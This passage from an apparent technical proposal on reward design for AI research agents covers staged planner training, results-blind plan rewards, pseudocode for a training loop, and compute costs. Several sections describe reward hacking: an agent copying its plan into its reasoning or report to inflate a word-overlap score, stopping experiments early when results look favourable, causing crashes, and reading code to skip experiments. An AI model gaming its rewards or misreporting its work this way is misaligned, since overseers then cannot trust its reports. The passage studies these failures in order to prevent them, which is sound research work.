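| In stages, without the reward for following the plan in each summary | 36.1 | 31.9 | 62.8 |

Training in stages did better than joint training on all three benchmarks, but the comparison changed both the schedule and the rewards, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The plans themselves did improve, since GPT-4.1 scored 39.8 on DeepResearchBench when it carried out plans from staged training and 37.5 with plans from joint training.

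The last row matters most for a research agent. Without a reward for doing what the plan assigned, the agent did worse on every benchmark than it had before reinforcement learning, even with a good plan and a reward for the final report. Leaving out the reward for graph structure also brought two of the three scores below their starting point. It lowered those two scores more than leaving out rubric coverage did, although rubric coverage had a larger weight in the formula. Differences in spread could explain this, but the researchers don't report them.

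Their planner could revise its plan once after seeing its first search results. Without this revision, the DeepResearchBench score fell from 41.8 to 35.1. A research agent might also benefit from revising its plan after a logged pilot, provided the developer scores only the final version and locks it before the main experiment.

Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, give evidence that training one part makes the other more valuable. Their agent breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for the answers. The planner's reward depends only on how well its questions match a decomposition written by people:

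R_plan = 2 × matched questions / (questions in the plan + questions in the answer key)

The part that runs the searches learns by imitating 14,604 filtered examples. The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Parts trained | 7-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Planner only | 33.8% | 18.1% |
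| Executor only | 33.6% | 24.2% |
| Both | 37.6% | 33.4% |

For the smaller model, training the planner added 5.5 points with an untrained executor and 9.3 with a trained one. For the larger model, the gains were 3.4 and 4.1 points. This is consistent with the idea that a good plan helps more when the agent can carry it out. But the planner's reward needs an answer key, which is reasonable to require for questions with known decompositions but much less so for original experiments.

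### Rewarding the plan only after failure

Some agents earn credit for their plans only when they fail. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained an agent to answer questions that require several searches, with this reward:

R = R_answer + [R_answer = 0] × (λ₁ × format score + λ₂ × plan score)

The term in square brackets is 1 if the answer shares no words with the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The plan score measures whether the agent's reasoning at each step matches the question it planned for that step. The researchers used this design so that credit for the plan wouldn't interfere with learning from answers that were at least partly correct. Removing the plan score lowered accuracy on the harder questions by 1.7 points for one 3-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for another.

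Copying this formula for experiments would be a mistake. If O replaced the answer score, the careless positive and the broken promise would both earn 1, while the rigorous null would earn only a fraction of its plan score. A correct answer is good evidence that a search agent did its job, but a positive result is much weaker evidence that an experiment was sound.

Qian and colleagues also found that agents can fake following a plan. Their plan score was based on the word overlap between each planned question and the matching reasoning. At first, more overlap always raised the score, so the agent learned to copy the plan into its reasoning, and training collapsed after about 90 steps. They prevented this by giving full credit once the overlap passed 0.25, so that further copying did not raise the score. A research agent could copy its plan into its report in the same way, which is another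 reason to check the run log instead of the agent's description of what it did.

### Partial credit after a late failure

In-principle acceptance pays all or nothing, which can make training unstable. In Hussain and colleagues' early experiments, a formatting error near the end of a long rollout set the reward to zero, even if the agent had already completed several good summaries. They switched to giving partial credit for the completed work. They also found that using the lowest summary score as the reward made training unstable, and replaced it with a softer average that still gives extra weight to low scores:

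M = N / Σ [1 / (1 + r_i)] − 1

N is the number of summaries and r_i is the score of summary i. If a developer applied the same formula to P and E, the reward would be 0.54 for the careless positive, 0.90 for the rigorous null and 0.39 for the broken promise. These figures fall between the average and the product, so a low execution score lowers the reward more than averaging would, but without removing nearly all of it.

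The developer could treat an experiment cut short by accident differently from one the agent chose to stop. If a server crashes after 20 of 24 runs, the agent could receive 20/24 of the locked amount. If the agent stops after 20 runs because the result looks good, it should receive nothing. The developer would also have to make sure the agent can't cause crashes when the results are going badly.

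### Where an outcome reward still belongs

Outcome rewards still suit engineering tasks, where the goal is a better system. Even then, the developer should reward only the gain measured in new runs, not in the runs the agent used to choose the method. In the earlier example with ten useless methods, rerunning the winner and the baseline with new seeds would reduce the expected gain from about 2.2 points to zero.

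Even this cleaner outcome could dominate the training signal if it were added to a plan score, because it varies more than the plan score. It would be simpler to keep the tasks separate, with an outcome reward for engineering tasks and a results-blind reward for experiments that test a hypothesis.

The developer can also reward correct conclusions when the true answer is known. For example, they could give the agent training code in which the sycophancy penalty has a known effect of 3 points in half of the tasks and no effect in the rest. The agent would be rewarded for identifying whether the penalty has an effect, so a correct null result would earn the same reward as a correct positive one.

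This reward favors rigor on average, because 12 runs per condition lead to the correct conclusion far more often than three. But an agent with access to the code might skip the experiment and read the code to find out whether the penalty works. The tasks would also have to resemble real research closely enough for the habits to carry over.

### The full loop

The pseudocode below combines the locked payment with separate credit for planning and execution. It is a proposal, and the numbers are only examples.

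```
for each training step:
    for each task in the batch:

        # Plan stage: nothing has run yet
        for j = 1 to 4:
            plan[j] = policy fills in the plan form
            if plan[j] fails a gate:
                P[j] = 0
            else:
                P[j] = weighted fraction of rubric items met
            lock plan[j] and P[j]
            approved[j] = (P[j] >= 0.7)

            # Run all approved plans and a few others
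            if approved[j]:
                run[j] = true
            else if plan[j] is safe and fits the budget:
                run[j] = true with probability 0.05
            else:
                run[j] = false

        # Execution stage
        for each plan j with run[j] = true:
            for l = 1 to 2:
                policy carries out plan[j]
                environment logs every run and hides
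                    test scores until all runs are complete
                separate grader approves or rejects changes
                policy writes the report
                E[j,l] = execution score, whatever the result
                F[j,l] = 1 if the log matches the plan and
                         its approved changes, otherwise 0

        # Rewards
        for j = 1 to 4:
            if approved[j]:
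                pay[j] = P[j] * average of F[j,1] and F[j,2]
            else:
                pay[j] = 0

            plan_advantage[j] = pay[j] - average pay for the task

        for each execution (j,l):
            execution_advantage[j,l] =
                E[j,l] - average E for plan j

        store the advantages with their tokens

    update the policy:
        plan tokens use plan_advantage
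        execution tokens use execution_advantage

    every 50 steps:
        experts mark a random sample of approved plans
            and the low-scored plans that ran,
            without seeing P or the results
        a second team repeats some of the experiments
        estimate how often the grader wrongly approves
            and wrongly rejects plans
        if either rate is too high:
            pause, repair the rubric or grader,
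            and return to an earlier version of the policy
```

The loop doesn't use the outcome score O. The result can still affect the reward through the execution grader, so the developer should keep testing that grader with swapped results.

Before using this loop, the developer would probably need to train the policy on plan scores alone. Otherwise, if all four plans for a task score below 0.7, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing about planning from that task. This first phase could use P directly as the reward, without the pass mark or any experiments. It should be short so that the plans stay feasible.

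### Running plans that scored badly

A developer who runs only approved plans can easily miss good plans that the grader rejected. For example, the grader might consistently reject an unfamiliar but valid control. The policy would then stop proposing that control, and the developer would have no completed experiments to show that it works.

Lin and colleagues kept their forecaster from deteriorating by running the proposals it rated highest. This reveals plans the grader overrates. To find plans it underrates, the developer also has to run a random sample of those with low scores.

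Suppose the grader rejects 1,000 plans that are safe and within budget, and the developer runs 50 of them. If experts judge 10 of the 50 to be sound, about 200 of the 1,000 rejected plans were probably sound. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 110 to 330 plans, but the estimate would be enough to reveal a serious problem.

A favorable result doesn't prove that the grader was wrong to reject a plan, since a careless experiment can produce one by chance. It is more useful to check whether the positive control worked, whether the experiment was as precise as planned, and whether a second team reached the same conclusion.

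A rejected plan earns no plan reward, even if the developer selects it to run. Otherwise, the agent could submit a poor plan and hope it was selected. The agent still earns an execution reward for carrying out the plan well, because it would otherwise have no reason to work carefully on these experiments.

### Cost in training runs

If all four plans pass, each task requires eight executions. At 30 training runs per sycophancy experiment, that is 240 runs per task. Training on as many tasks as Wu and Lu did (16 per step for 400 steps) would therefore take about 1.5 million runs.

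The developer would therefore have to use much smaller experiments. Falck and colleagues set a limit of one hour on one-seventh of a GPU. With that limit, the same number of executions would take about 7,300 GPU-hours, not counting the computing power for the agent and the graders. Few experiments that train language models would fit within the limit, so the agent might have to practice on very small models. It is unclear how well planning habits from small experiments would carry over to large ones.

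Another way to save computing power is to run only a random quarter of the approved plans. The agent wouldn't know in advance which ones the developer would choose. If plans that didn't run earned P, and broken promises earned zero, a plan the agent could never follow would still earn 0.75P on average. To remove this incentive, the developer could charge 3P for a broken promise:

0.75 × P + 0.25 × (−3P) = 0

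A plan that the agent always follows would still earn P. But the large penalty would make training noisier and increase the spread of rewards within a group, so a few penalties could hide the differences between good plans. It would also be unfair if the log recorded an accident as a broken promise. A developer could start by running every approved plan on tasks that need little compute, then run fewer once the agent reliably does what it promises.
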